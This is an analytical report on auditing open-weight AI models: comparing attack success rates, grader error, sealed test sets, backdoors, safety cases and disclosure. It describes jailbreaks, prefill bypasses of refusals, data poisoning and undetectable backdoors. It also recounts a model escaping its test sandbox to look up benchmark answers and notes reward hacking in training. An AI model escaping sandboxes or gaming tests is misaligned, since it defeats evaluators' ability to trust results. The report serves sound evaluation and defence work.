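DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and outsiders soon published safety results that seemed to contradict each other. Cisco reported that its attacks succeeded on all 50 harmful requests. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1: Which One is Safer?* (Arrieta et al.) reported unsafe answers to about 12 per cent of 1,260 requests. In FAR.AI's later study of prefilling, a version of R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83 per cent of requests when asked directly.

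| | Cisco | Arrieta and colleagues | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 50, drawn at random from the public HarmBench set | 1,260, written by an automated tool | 179, mostly about weapons |
| Attack | Automated jailbreak | None | None |
| What counted as success | The jailbreak worked | The answer was unsafe | Any of 115 answers was harmful |
| Grading | Software, with human checks | Software, with human checks | Two AI graders |
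| Reported rate | 100% | 12% | 83% |

Cisco's attack on R1 succeeded on all 50 requests, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 93 to 100 per cent for the success rate. This is good evidence that the attack would work on nearly all similar requests. The main problem with the result, more than the small number of requests, is that it doesn't show how often R1 would answer such requests without the attack.

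FAR.AI's direct requests had a much higher success rate than those of Arrieta and colleagues, but FAR.AI also tried each one 115 times. If each attempt had only a 1.5 per cent chance of getting a harmful answer, 115 attempts would produce at least one for about 82 per cent of requests.

The audits also covered different weights. Arrieta and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1, and this model may refuse more or less often than R1. The three rates could therefore all be correct, but their average would be meaningless. Ranking R1 against another model by taking one rate from each of two audits would be worse.

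Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a model's harm rate depends partly on the attack, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and how testers draw their samples. Changing any of these can change the rate while the weights stay the same.

### When attack success rates are comparable

According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of attack success rates is meaningful if it meets two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the rates estimate quantities worth comparing. The second is measurement validity, which means that each test measures its quantity accurately. The paper compares a failure of coherence to a medical trial that sets three-year survival on one treatment against two-year survival on another, which would be unfair however many patients took part.

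To define an attack success rate, evaluators have to specify what counts as a harmful answer, which requests the attacker might make, what the attacker can do, and how to combine several answers to the same request. If request i gets a harmful answer with probability pᵢ, the success rate for one attempt is the average of pᵢ over all requests. The rate for at least one success in k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. These two rates can be very different. Suppose one model always gives harmful answers to two requests out of ten and never to the other eight. The success rate is 20 per cent whether the attacker makes one attempt or 49. If another model has a 20 per cent chance of giving a harmful answer to each of the ten requests, the rate for one attempt is also 20 per cent, but in 49 attempts the model is almost certain to give a harmful answer to all ten at least once.

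Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar effect when they varied how randomly Llama 2 chose its words. The success rate for one attempt stayed at about 20 per cent except at the most random settings. The rate of at least one success in 49 attempts rose with the randomness, because some requests went from almost no chance of a harmful answer to a small chance.

Some published comparisons of jailbreak methods count success differently for each method. In one, a new method scored 89 per cent against an older method's 31 per cent on the same Llama 2 model. The new method counted as successful if any of 392 attempts produced a harmful answer, while the older one was judged on a single answer. The new method may well be better, but comparing these two figures can't establish that.

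Chouldechova and colleagues also tried 160 plain requests, without a jailbreak, on a Llama 2 model. They made 50 attempts at each request, and 83 per cent of the requests got at least one answer that the grader counted as harmful. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks had scored 88 per cent on this model with about 50 attempts, and many of the others scored below 60 per cent. The graders differed, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that repeated attempts accounted for much of the jailbreaks' apparent success.

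A test can be invalid because its requests are not clearly harmful, and a high success rate on such requests is little evidence of danger. The same set of 160 included a question about tips for using adult dating apps, which most people would not consider harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's usage policy and judged that answering would clearly break it in only one case.

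They limit their argument to cases where people compare rates. A tester who finds one working jailbreak has still found it, whatever the denominator.

### How grader error can reverse a comparison

Using the same grader for two models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the grader may make different mistakes on each. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each give harmful answers to half of all requests, and the grader is right about 80 per cent of the answers from each model. It still reports an attack success rate of 46 per cent for one model and 60 per cent for the other. With 100 answers from each, the errors behind those figures are:

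| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers the grader catches | 38 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Harmless answers it wrongly counts as harmful | 8 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Reported attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

If α is the true success rate, t is the share of harmful answers that the grader catches, and f is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly counts, then on average

reported rate = tα + f(1 − α)

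Evaluators who know t and f can work backwards:

α = (reported rate − f) / (t − f)

For model B, this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 50 per cent. Model A's figures give the same answer.

To estimate t and f, people have to grade a sample of answers from each model by hand. A small sample gives too imprecise an estimate. If they check 50 harmless answers and find that the grader misclassified 15 of them, the 95 per cent interval for f runs from roughly 18 to 45 per cent. The correction also assumes that the hand grades are correct, which is doubtful for answers that only a specialist could judge.

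Several studies that Chouldechova and colleagues cite suggest such errors are common. Two graders, one based on fixed rules and one on GPT-4, often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Another study found that reported success rates fell as models wrote longer answers, perhaps because length affected the grader. AI graders can also favour answers written by the same model they run on.

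The attack can also cause grading errors. Some jailbreaks add nonsense text to a request, which may lead the model to make things up, and common graders sometimes count invented answers as harmful. One grader counted answers containing only an end-of-text marker as harmful until the researchers filtered them out. Two jailbreaks could therefore appear to differ in strength when they differ only in how often they cause grading errors.

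### The case for and against secret prompts

CAISI keeps its 30 hacking requests and its biology questions private, for good reasons. A published set of harmful requests could give attackers ideas, and a developer could train a model to refuse those exact requests while it still complies with similar ones. A public capability test and its answers can also end up in the training data.

CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2's programming show why CAISI values private tasks. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public benchmark of software problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 per cent, about 12 points behind Claude Opus 4.8. On PortBench, a private benchmark in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, it scored 41.7 per cent, 19 points behind Opus 4.8. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly less capable than the older Opus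 4.6 on the private benchmark.

That doesn't prove that GLM-5.2 had memorized public answers. The two benchmarks test different skills, and GLM-5.2 may be worse at rewriting programs. An outsider with PortBench could investigate, perhaps by looking for tasks that unfairly favour one model, but CAISI hasn't released it. Keeping the test secret protects it from contamination but also makes it harder for outsiders to find any mistakes in it.

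When several teams test a model with the same public prompts, their agreement provides less evidence than it seems to. Kaur considers whether a model gives harmful answers to 1 request in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. Getting no harmful answers to 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so it barely helps to decide between them. If ten teams each got this result on a different set of 520 prompts, the combined ratio would be 0.77¹⁰, or about 0.07, which is fairly strong evidence for the lower rate. Ten such results on the same 520 prompts would be much weaker evidence, because the later teams would mostly be confirming what the first had already found.

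### Making private tests checkable

Detailed logs are the simplest remedy. Chouldechova and colleagues often could not tell how published studies had calculated their success rates, and the studies' code often omitted the calculation. They had to run new experiments because the existing records were too sparse to reanalyse. If evaluators record every answer and score separately, others can later calculate the success rate for one attempt, three attempts or fifty. A public log can replace each harmful request with a number and a broad category, and the evaluator can share the full text with trusted colleagues.

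Evaluators can also seal a test set by publishing a checksum of the prompt file before testing and giving a copy of the file to another institute. If anyone later questions the result, that institute can check that the prompts match the checksum and rerun the test. A match shows that nobody changed the prompts after seeing the results, but a reviewer still has to read the prompts to judge whether they are good. Once the test is out of date, the evaluator can publish any prompts that are safe to release.

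Sealed tests suit open-weight models particularly well. To test a closed model, an evaluator normally has to send the prompts to the company's servers, where the company could read and train on them. An evaluator who runs downloaded weights can keep the prompts on their own machines. They should grade the answers there too, since an outside grading service would see both the prompts and the answers.

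Institutes can go further and exchange tests. They don't need to arrange access to the model, because each can download it. CAISI could send its 30 hacking requests to Japan's institute, which would run them on its own copy of GLM-5.2 with its own grader. If the results differed, the two could exchange answers and grade each other's:

| | CAISI's grader | Japan's grader |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from CAISI's copy | Result 1 | Result 2 |
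| Answers from Japan's copy | Result 3 | Result 4 |

A large difference between the columns would suggest that the graders judged answers differently, while a large difference between the rows would suggest that the institutes ran the model differently. Regrading a few hundred saved answers takes very little work compared with running a hacking test.

UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 jointly, which let each institute contribute expertise and look for the other's mistakes before publication. But a joint assessment produces only one result, so for an important claim, the institutes would learn more if they tested separately and recorded their conclusions before comparing them.

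### What an audit should disclose

An evaluator should publish the details below. If a detail would help an attacker, the evaluator should instead give it to at least one outside organization that can rerun the test. The evaluator should also state in its report which details it withheld and who has seen them.

- The exact weights, with a checksum, their numerical precision, any changes the evaluator made to them, and who hosted the model.
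- The harness and its version, the system prompt, the chat template, the reasoning level, the degree of randomness, and whether the model received its earlier reasoning.
- The tools, internet access, time and tokens available for each attempt.
- The number of attempts at each task or request, and whether the score is an average, a best result or a combination of several.
- The tasks or requests, how the evaluator chose them, and how many there were in each subject.
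- Every attack the evaluator tried, including the failures, and whether the evaluator chose the best attack on separate requests.
- The grader, its version and instructions, and its error rates for each model and attack, based on answers that people graded by hand.
- The result of each attempt, including empty answers, blocked requests, crashes and anything left out of the score.
- Any settings the evaluator changed after seeing results, with the scores from before and after.
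- The dates of the tests, and the source of any score that the evaluator took from someone else.
- Who paid for the audit, and whether the evaluator sells a competing model or a product that protects against the attacks.

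## What only the developer can supply

Outside evaluators can publish every detail of their own tests, but some safety claims depend on what the developer did before it released the weights. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access includes the weights and activations, so the auditor can also inspect the model and fine-tune it. "Outside-the-box" access gives the auditor records such as the training data, code, documentation and results of the developer's own tests.

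An open-weight release gives everyone white-box access but often few of these records. Evaluators can still measure what an attacker could do with the model. The missing records matter more for claims about why the model behaves as it does, or about something it might do only rarely.

### The developer's records

Moonshot did not disclose the training data or methods when it launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Without the data, outsiders can't confirm that a developer removed hazardous material, or that the model wasn't trained on the answers to a public test.

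Third parties can look for traces of the training data in the model. If they supply the first half of an obscure document and the model writes the second half word for word, it almost certainly trained on a copy. If it doesn't, the document may still have been in the training data, because models memorize only a small part of what they are trained on. This method can therefore refute a claim that the developer removed everything on a subject, but can't confirm it. For most claims about misuse, it is better to test whether the model has the relevant knowledge, including after fine-tuning. Evaluators can avoid the problem of memorized test answers by writing new tasks after the model's release.

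Records of training objectives and incidents are harder to replace. Developers reward models for certain results during training, and a model may learn to get the reward in ways nobody wanted. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) recalls that in August, Kimi K3 escaped a test sandbox, an isolated computer environment, and looked up a benchmark's answers online. Outsiders can repeat that test. But if Kimi K3 did something similar during training, only Moonshot could know how often, and whether later training stopped the behaviour or just taught the model to avoid it in tests.

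Without the developer's training records, outsiders can't rule out rare misconduct. Suppose a model cheats on one task in 100,000. An evaluator would need about 300,000 tasks to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it cheat at least once. Few outsiders can afford to run that many long tasks, whereas a developer may already have the logs of millions of training attempts. The best substitute is to build situations that should make cheating more common, but the evaluator has to guess which situations will do that.

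If a developer leaves some test results unpublished, outsiders can't conclude that its testing found nothing serious. A company could run ten tests and publish the three most reassuring. Outsiders can run their own tests, but a trial with human participants takes months, and the developer may already have the answer. Publication also lets outsiders challenge the developer's methods. For example, OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* lists the models OpenAI compared with gpt-oss, so outsiders can argue that it chose the wrong ones.

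Usage records from a developer's hosted service would show what customers ask for and how much misuse the filters catch. Without those records, outsiders can't support a claim that misuse of the service is rare, though they can count altered copies on Hugging Face and read reports of real attacks from police and security firms. Nobody, including the developer, has complete records of how much people misuse the downloaded model, because a careful criminal would run it in private.

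### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the missing comparison

Developers also keep the versions of a model that they never release. These matter most when a developer claims to have made a model safer, because outsiders have only the version after the change and can't compare it with the one before. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is an example.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, published in October 2026, describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on a large body of text. Its hacking ability grew along with this training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot traced the growth to security material in the data for mid-training, an intermediate stage, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the open-weight release, Moonshot removed both but kept general coding tasks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking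 ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot did not want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

Moonshot measured the effect with an unpublished test that uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and keeps the software's defences switched on. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to build an exploit that runs arbitrary code. Maier gives the scores for the two versions of K3.1 Pro, and Constantin adds those for two other models.

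| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there were 21 |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro trained without the data removal | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

The last column is an inference from the percentages. If every model attempted the same tasks, 21 is the smallest number of tasks that could produce all four scores, and any other possible total below 200 is a multiple of 21.

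If there were 21 tasks, removing the data changed the number of failures by only two, which could easily be luck. If the two versions were equally capable and their six failures fell between them at random, one version would still have at least two more failures than the other about two-thirds of the time. A test with several times as many tasks would be more convincing, and Moonshot could clear this up by giving the number of tasks.

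Even at face value, removing the data had a small effect. The extra training raised the score by 57.2 points without the removal and by 47.7 points with it, so the removal prevented about a sixth of the gain. Moonshot removed the material only from the later stages, and K3.1 Pro started from Kimi K3, which had already learned from its own training data. Maier's claim that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose is generous, because the training included security tasks and outsiders can't see whether they rewarded working exploits.

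Outsiders can't check the comparison because they have neither the test nor the unfiltered version. If Moonshot published the test, outsiders could try to reproduce the released version's 81.0 per cent, but not the unfiltered version's 90.5 per cent. They would also need to know whether the versions differed in any other way, such as how long each was trained. Moonshot has a good reason not to publish the unfiltered version, because attackers could then use the more capable model. It could instead let a government institute run its own hacking tasks on both versions without keeping a copy of either.

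### What the released weights can show

Moonshot has since published the weights, and its *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page lists 2.8 trillion parameters. Outsiders can now measure how well the released model hacks, which matters more to a potential victim than how much better it might have been. They could start with ExploitBench, on which NIST reported a score of 32 per cent for Kimi K3.

Third parties can also check Moonshot's claim that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports results from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which assessed the model before the weights were public. On the company's Cyber Index, Kimi K3 scored 41 per cent and K3.1 Pro scored 64 per cent. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 57 per cent, which puts it behind K3.1 Pro, whereas it was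 ahead in Moonshot's own test. K3.1 Pro may therefore have raised the level of hacking ability available in open weights, even if it didn't pass the best closed models. On another Artificial Analysis hacking test, the score rose from 58 to 95 per cent, which is so close to the maximum that the test could hardly detect further improvement.

Those scores came from a hosted model, so evaluators should repeat some of the tasks on the download, as with Kimi K3.

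The most useful experiment would be to try to undo the data removal by fine-tuning the released model on public security material and measuring how much its hacking improves. If a week of training took it from 81 to 90 per cent on a comparable test, a serious attacker could undo the removal in only a week. By the same rough arithmetic as for Amazon's Ergo, full fine-tuning of a model this size would take 560 processors and about $40,000 a day, while training an adapter would take at least 70 processors and $5,000 a day. Refusals would be a much smaller obstacle, since FAR.AI got past them with one short prefilled opening in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*.

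Researchers could also study the filtering indirectly by training two copies of a smaller open-weight model, one with security material and one without. This would show roughly how much such filtering can achieve, but not how well Moonshot did it.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai instead put GLM-5.3 on its own subscription service on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. It released them on 28 August, later than announced, according to the German news site KIberblick's *GLM-5.3*. The Chinese outlet IT Home reports in its article on *GLM-5.3* that Z.ai described the delay as two extra weeks of comprehensive security assessment.

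*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly delaying the release of open weights for safety reasons. The researcher saw Z.ai's delay as a sign that risk management in China was maturing. Concordia was not a neutral observer, because it had recently written a risk framework with Z.ai, but the delay did depart from usual practice.

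Z.ai also published some unflattering results. In a model card section on "emergent cyber capability", it acknowledges that hacking skills developed faster than expected, particularly in the later stages of an attack. On ExploitGym, another test of exploit writing, GLM-5.3 scored 105 with a two-hour limit and 130 with six hours, compared with 29 and 39 for GLM-5.2. The score was still rising with the longer limit, so even Z.ai's figures don't show the most the model could do. *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026) also reports that the company used the model to find more than 2,400 flaws in 269 software projects.

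These accounts leave out who carried out the assessment, which attackers it considered, whether it included a copy of the model without refusals, and what result would have led Z.ai to keep the weights private. They also leave out whether Z.ai changed the model during those two weeks. Only an outsider who saved GLM-5.3's answers from the hosted service in mid-August could look for changes by comparing them with answers from the released weights.

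Z.ai said it had added systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights. The *GLM-5.3* page shows that the model has its own licence, which requires a security review only from organizations that have annual revenue above $10 billion and offer the model as a service to others. That requirement could apply to a large cloud company, but not to a criminal running the model on a rented server. A safety case built on the August assessment would need to show that the model was acceptable without the screening and monitoring, and outsiders can't tell whether the assessment considered that.

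### Backdoors that testing may never find

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger chosen by whoever planted it. For example, a bank's assistant might work normally for years, then approve a payment when a message contains a certain phrase.

The developer may not know about a backdoor in its own model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) found that 250 documents planted in the training data could install a simple backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models needed no more planted documents than the smaller ones, although they trained on far more text. The trigger only made the models write gibberish, so the experiment doesn't show that a more sophisticated backdoor would be as easy to plant.

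Finding a backdoor's trigger by guessing is infeasible. A trigger of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10²⁰ possibilities, and trying them all at a million a second would take about three million years. Evaluators with the weights can instead look for signs of a backdoor inside the model, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves that this can fail too.

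One of their methods uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Let f be an honest classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The altered classifier f̃ checks whether an input x contains a valid signature:

f̃(x) = the attacker's chosen answer, if the signature is valid
f̃(x) = f(x), otherwise

To find an input on which f and f̃ differ, an auditor with only black-box access would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. This method doesn't hide the signature check from someone who can examine the network itself.

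Their other method also withstands white-box access. It applies to simple networks whose first layer is random numbers that training leaves unchanged. A malicious trainer draws these numbers from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern. Anyone who knows the pattern can flip the network's answer by slightly changing an input. For one type of network, distinguishing the two distributions is as hard as a problem related to those behind lattice cryptography. Even an auditor with the whole network and all its training data couldn't tell them apart in any practical amount of time.

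The proof assumes that this problem is hard and that a malicious trainer controls the random numbers. Developers train every layer of a modern language model, so the white-box result doesn't apply directly to GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. But it does refute the general belief that anyone with the weights could find any backdoor by looking hard enough. *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to current models. It presents backdoors for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, that an auditor with the weights couldn't feasibly trigger. This is weaker than being undetectable, because the auditor might still notice the unusual circuitry.

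Evaluators have done better against less carefully hidden behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to discover its aim. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had neither, failed. No team had the weights without the data, as someone auditing an open-weight release usually does, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. In Taylor and colleagues' later game, auditors who could fine-tune the models still classified only two of five correctly, which suggests that the weights alone may not be enough. However, that game concerned hidden ability, which may be harder to recognize than a hidden aim.

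*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), a paper by Microsoft researchers, describes a scanner that looks for backdoors in open-weight models. Models with backdoors tend to memorize the examples used to plant them, so the scanner tries to extract those examples and reconstruct the trigger from them. It works best when the trigger always produces much the same output, and it might miss a backdoor that subtly weakens computer code.

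In all these experiments, researchers planted the behaviour themselves and knew the correct answer. Nobody knows what share of real backdoors the same methods would catch, so a clean scan of a released model is evidence only that it has no backdoor of the kinds the scanner can find.

The developer could let auditors search the training data for planted documents. Finding none would be good evidence against sabotage by an outsider, but much weaker evidence against sabotage by the developer. A dishonest developer could hand over false records or, with a method like the one for random layers, genuine data that shows no sign of the sabotage. A company worried about the developer would need someone to watch the training as it happened, which is impossible after release.

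### The case for managing without the developer

Outside evaluators may need less of this evidence than it seems, because criminals who download a model don't have its training data, unfiltered versions or test logs either. They have to work with the published weights and their own resources. An evaluator with the same weights and more resources can try nearly everything a criminal could, and the developer's records would mostly save time.

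Outsiders with the weights can also do more than most auditors of closed models. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that white-box access allows stronger attacks, closer study of a model's internal workings, and fine-tuning to reveal hidden abilities. Companies that let auditors study a closed model can limit the time or the subjects, see the auditors' prompts, or ask to review the findings before publication. Nobody can impose these conditions on someone who has already downloaded the model. A hundred groups each trying something different may well discover more than a single approved auditor would with a complete set of documents.

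Developers' own evaluations miss things too. CAISI got a higher ExploitBench score from GLM-5.3 than Z.ai did, although the two may have counted attempts differently. A public jailbreak written for DeepSeek V4-Pro's predecessor also worked on V4-Pro, and OpenAI changed its worst-case training of gpt-oss in response to outside reviewers. A developer's safety case might contain more evidence than an outsider's and still be wrong.

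This argument is strongest for misuse, where the attacker and the evaluator have the same materials. It is weaker for backdoors, because whoever planted one knows the trigger and the evaluator doesn't. It also assumes that someone carries out the evaluation.

### An outside safety case for GLM-5.2

GLM-5.2 is a good model for testing how far outsiders can get, because at least five organizations have published results on its hacking ability. The claim below concerns a modest attacker:

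*An untrained person with $1,000 and a month cannot use GLM-5.2, with its refusals removed, to break into a small company's network and steal data.*

The argument is that the model failed at similar tasks under conditions at least as favourable as those this attacker would have. It holds only if every premise in the table is true.

| Premise | Outside evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Testers used the model that the attacker can download. | CAISI ran the public weights on its own servers. | Good |
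| 2. The set-up let the model work properly. | CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's scores, but neither involved a long task with tools. | Fair |
| 3. Refusals did not hide its hacking ability. | It refused none of CAISI's exploit tasks and none of SaferAI's hacking tasks. | Good |
| 4. The model fails at multi-step attacks. | It completed none of Irregular's scenarios, and averaged step 11 of 32 on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network. | Fair |
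| 5. A real small company is at least as hard to attack. | None | **Lacking** |
| 6. A person working with the model does no better than the model alone. | None | **Lacking** |
| 7. Fine-tuning that this attacker could afford, or find already done, would not change the result. | None | **Lacking** |
| 8. Better tools will not change the result while people still use the model. | None | **Lacking** |

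Premise 4 is weaker than it looks, because an average of 11 steps doesn't rule out a true success rate of, say, 5 per cent. A full attempt on the simulated network costs about $46, so $1,000 would buy 21. At a 5 per cent success rate, 21 independent attempts would give an attacker about a 66 per cent chance of at least one success.

Premise 5 fails because companies vary so much. A firm with good monitoring would be harder to attack than the undefended simulated network, while a firm with one server and a two-year-old flaw might be much easier. An evaluator could narrow the claim to companies that install updates promptly, then build practice networks to match. The narrower claim would be easier to support but would no longer cover the companies most at risk.

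To support premise 6, someone would have to run a trial in which untrained people use the model on a practice network. These people might help the model by noticing when it is stuck, or they might hinder it. To support premise 7, a skilled team would have to fine-tune the model on hacking tasks and test it again. There is already reason to doubt premise 7, because Z.ai says further training alone turned the same base into GLM-5.3. Z.ai spent far more than $1,000, but an attacker could use a copy that someone else had paid to train.

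Z.ai could make some of this easier, for example by publishing its training records or fine-tuning results, but outsiders with enough money and staff could do the work on premises 5 to 7 themselves. Neither outsiders nor Z.ai could establish premise 8, because it depends on what other people invent. Either could only show a wide margin of safety, and the results for premise 4 don't suggest there is one.

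The evidence so far supports a much narrower claim, that GLM-5.2, working alone and without further training, did not complete Irregular's simulated attacks in tests during 2026. GLM-5.2 also probably adds little marginal risk, because attackers have been able to download GLM-5.3 since 28 August, and it is better at hacking in every published comparison. But a company with an unpatched server is still at risk from attackers using either model.

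Suppose a bank wants to know that GLM-5.2 contains no backdoor that would make the bank's assistant approve fraudulent payments. Showing this would require clean training data, a scanner that catches the relevant kinds of backdoor, and an honest developer. Outsiders can run a scanner, but they don't know how many real backdoors it would miss. They can't inspect the data unless Z.ai provides it, and they would then have to trust Z.ai to provide all of it. The bank would do better to design the system so that no message from the model can approve a payment by itself.

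## Reporting and acting on findings when the weights cannot be recalled

Most responses to a problem in an open-weight model have to address it without changing the released weights. The developer can publish a safer version, but an attacker will keep the old one.

### What a finding can still change

Companies that host the model can usually act first, by adding a filter, closing abusive accounts or no longer offering the model. These steps prevent more misuse when the model is very large, since few people own the hardware to run it themselves. At 4 bits per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 1.4 TB, enough to fill 18 processors with 80 GB of memory each. But attackers blocked by one host's filter may just move to another host, such as the unfiltered service on which Agarwal tested Kimi K3.

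Platforms that distribute weights can take a file down, which would inconvenience a beginner, but anyone with a copy could upload it elsewhere. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face carries thousands of copies of open-weight models with their safeguards deliberately removed, so takedowns are evidently not routine there.

Organizations that have built on the model can add their own filter, remove a risky tool or switch to another model. Defenders can install security updates sooner if they learn that a free model can now exploit the flaws those updates fix. Schneier (2026) argues in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that trying to control such capabilities is futile and that policy should turn to defence. Defence does matter more once the weights are public. But a small company with no security staff can't patch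 faster just because someone publishes a report, and a filter added by a company hosting the model might still protect it from an attack.

Withdrawing a model can also hurt defenders. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack because the safeguards on American models hindered the analysis, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

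The developer can use a finding in its next release. For example, Moonshot removed security material from K3.1 Pro's later training data, but this did not change the Kimi K3 weights people had already downloaded.

### Disclosing a flaw that nobody can patch

Security researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker privately. They publish the details once a fix is out or a deadline, often 90 days, has passed. By the time attackers read about the flaw, most users can protect themselves.

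Delaying publication achieves less when a model's weights are open. Suppose an evaluator finds a jailbreak, and 60 per cent of the model's use passes through services that could filter it out. A month's private notice would give those services time to add the filter. The other 40 per cent would be as exposed after a year as on the first day. The evaluator can't warn those users privately, because nobody has a list of everyone who downloaded the weights. A bank that runs the model on its own servers will probably hear about the jailbreak only when the evaluator publishes.

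The evaluator should therefore keep the finding between themselves and the hosts for about as long as the hosts need to add a filter. The evaluator can then publish the jailbreak's success rate and cost but withhold its text. The text stays useful to attackers for as long as anyone runs the downloaded weights, so it can't eventually be published in full the way a patched software flaw can. Withholding it protects almost nobody if the jailbreak is already on social media, as DeepSeek V4-Pro's was.

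The right people to tell first depend on the finding:

| Finding | Whom to tell first | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak | The developer, the main hosts and large deployers | Add filters, and train the next version to resist it |
| A suspected backdoor | A government institute and large deployers, since the developer may have planted it | Limit what the model controls, or replace it |
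| A flaw the model found in someone else's software | The software's maker | Fix it in the usual way |
| A high score on a dangerous task | Governments and likely targets | Strengthen defences |

A high score needs little secrecy, because attackers can discover what the model can do by running it.

### The eleven days before Kimi K3's weights came out

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. Chang (2026) confirms in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* that they came out that day. Evaluators therefore had eleven days to test the hosted model and influence the release. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July, which left four days to act on it before the weights came out.

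If the two institutes had found something alarming, Moonshot could have delayed the release. OpenAI had postponed gpt-oss for further safety tests in July 2025, and Z.ai would hold back GLM-5.3 for two weeks that August. Hosts could also have prepared filters for the first day. Those filters would have mattered because much of the model's use was likely to move away from Moonshot. The company had stopped accepting new subscriptions by 20 July because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026).

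The findings gave Moonshot little reason to delay the release, since Kimi K3 was better at hacking than earlier open-weight models but well behind the best closed ones. The published assessment contains no recommendation about the release. It covered a hosted model, but the release would let attackers modify the weights. To test that risk properly before 27 July, the institutes would have needed the weights, which only Moonshot could supply.

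They would probably have needed more time too. In a 2025 comparison of developers, the Future of Life Institute, a safety non-profit, reported the longest continuous access each had given an outside evaluator before a release. OpenAI had allowed two to three weeks, Google DeepMind three to five, and xAI more than five.

Moonshot alone decided whether to publish. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI is a regulator. China's government had the most direct authority over Moonshot, a Chinese company. *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, warns developers that they could face Chinese restrictions on sending frontier weights abroad, but no such restriction stopped the release of Kimi K3. The European Commission could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until 2 August, six days after the weights came out.

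American officials could have pressured American hosts, but not someone in another country who had a copy. Closed models are easier for a government to stop. In June 2026, US export controls briefly took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline worldwide, as 虎嗅网 also recounts.

### What EU law requires of an open model's developer

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, so Moonshot already had duties under it in July 2026 if it offered Kimi K3 in the EU. The law firm WSGR lists these duties in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Providers need technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

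Fully open-source models are exempt from some of the general duties unless they pose systemic risk. A developer therefore can't avoid evaluating a model with systemic risk by making it open source.

The Act presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of that number is

training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

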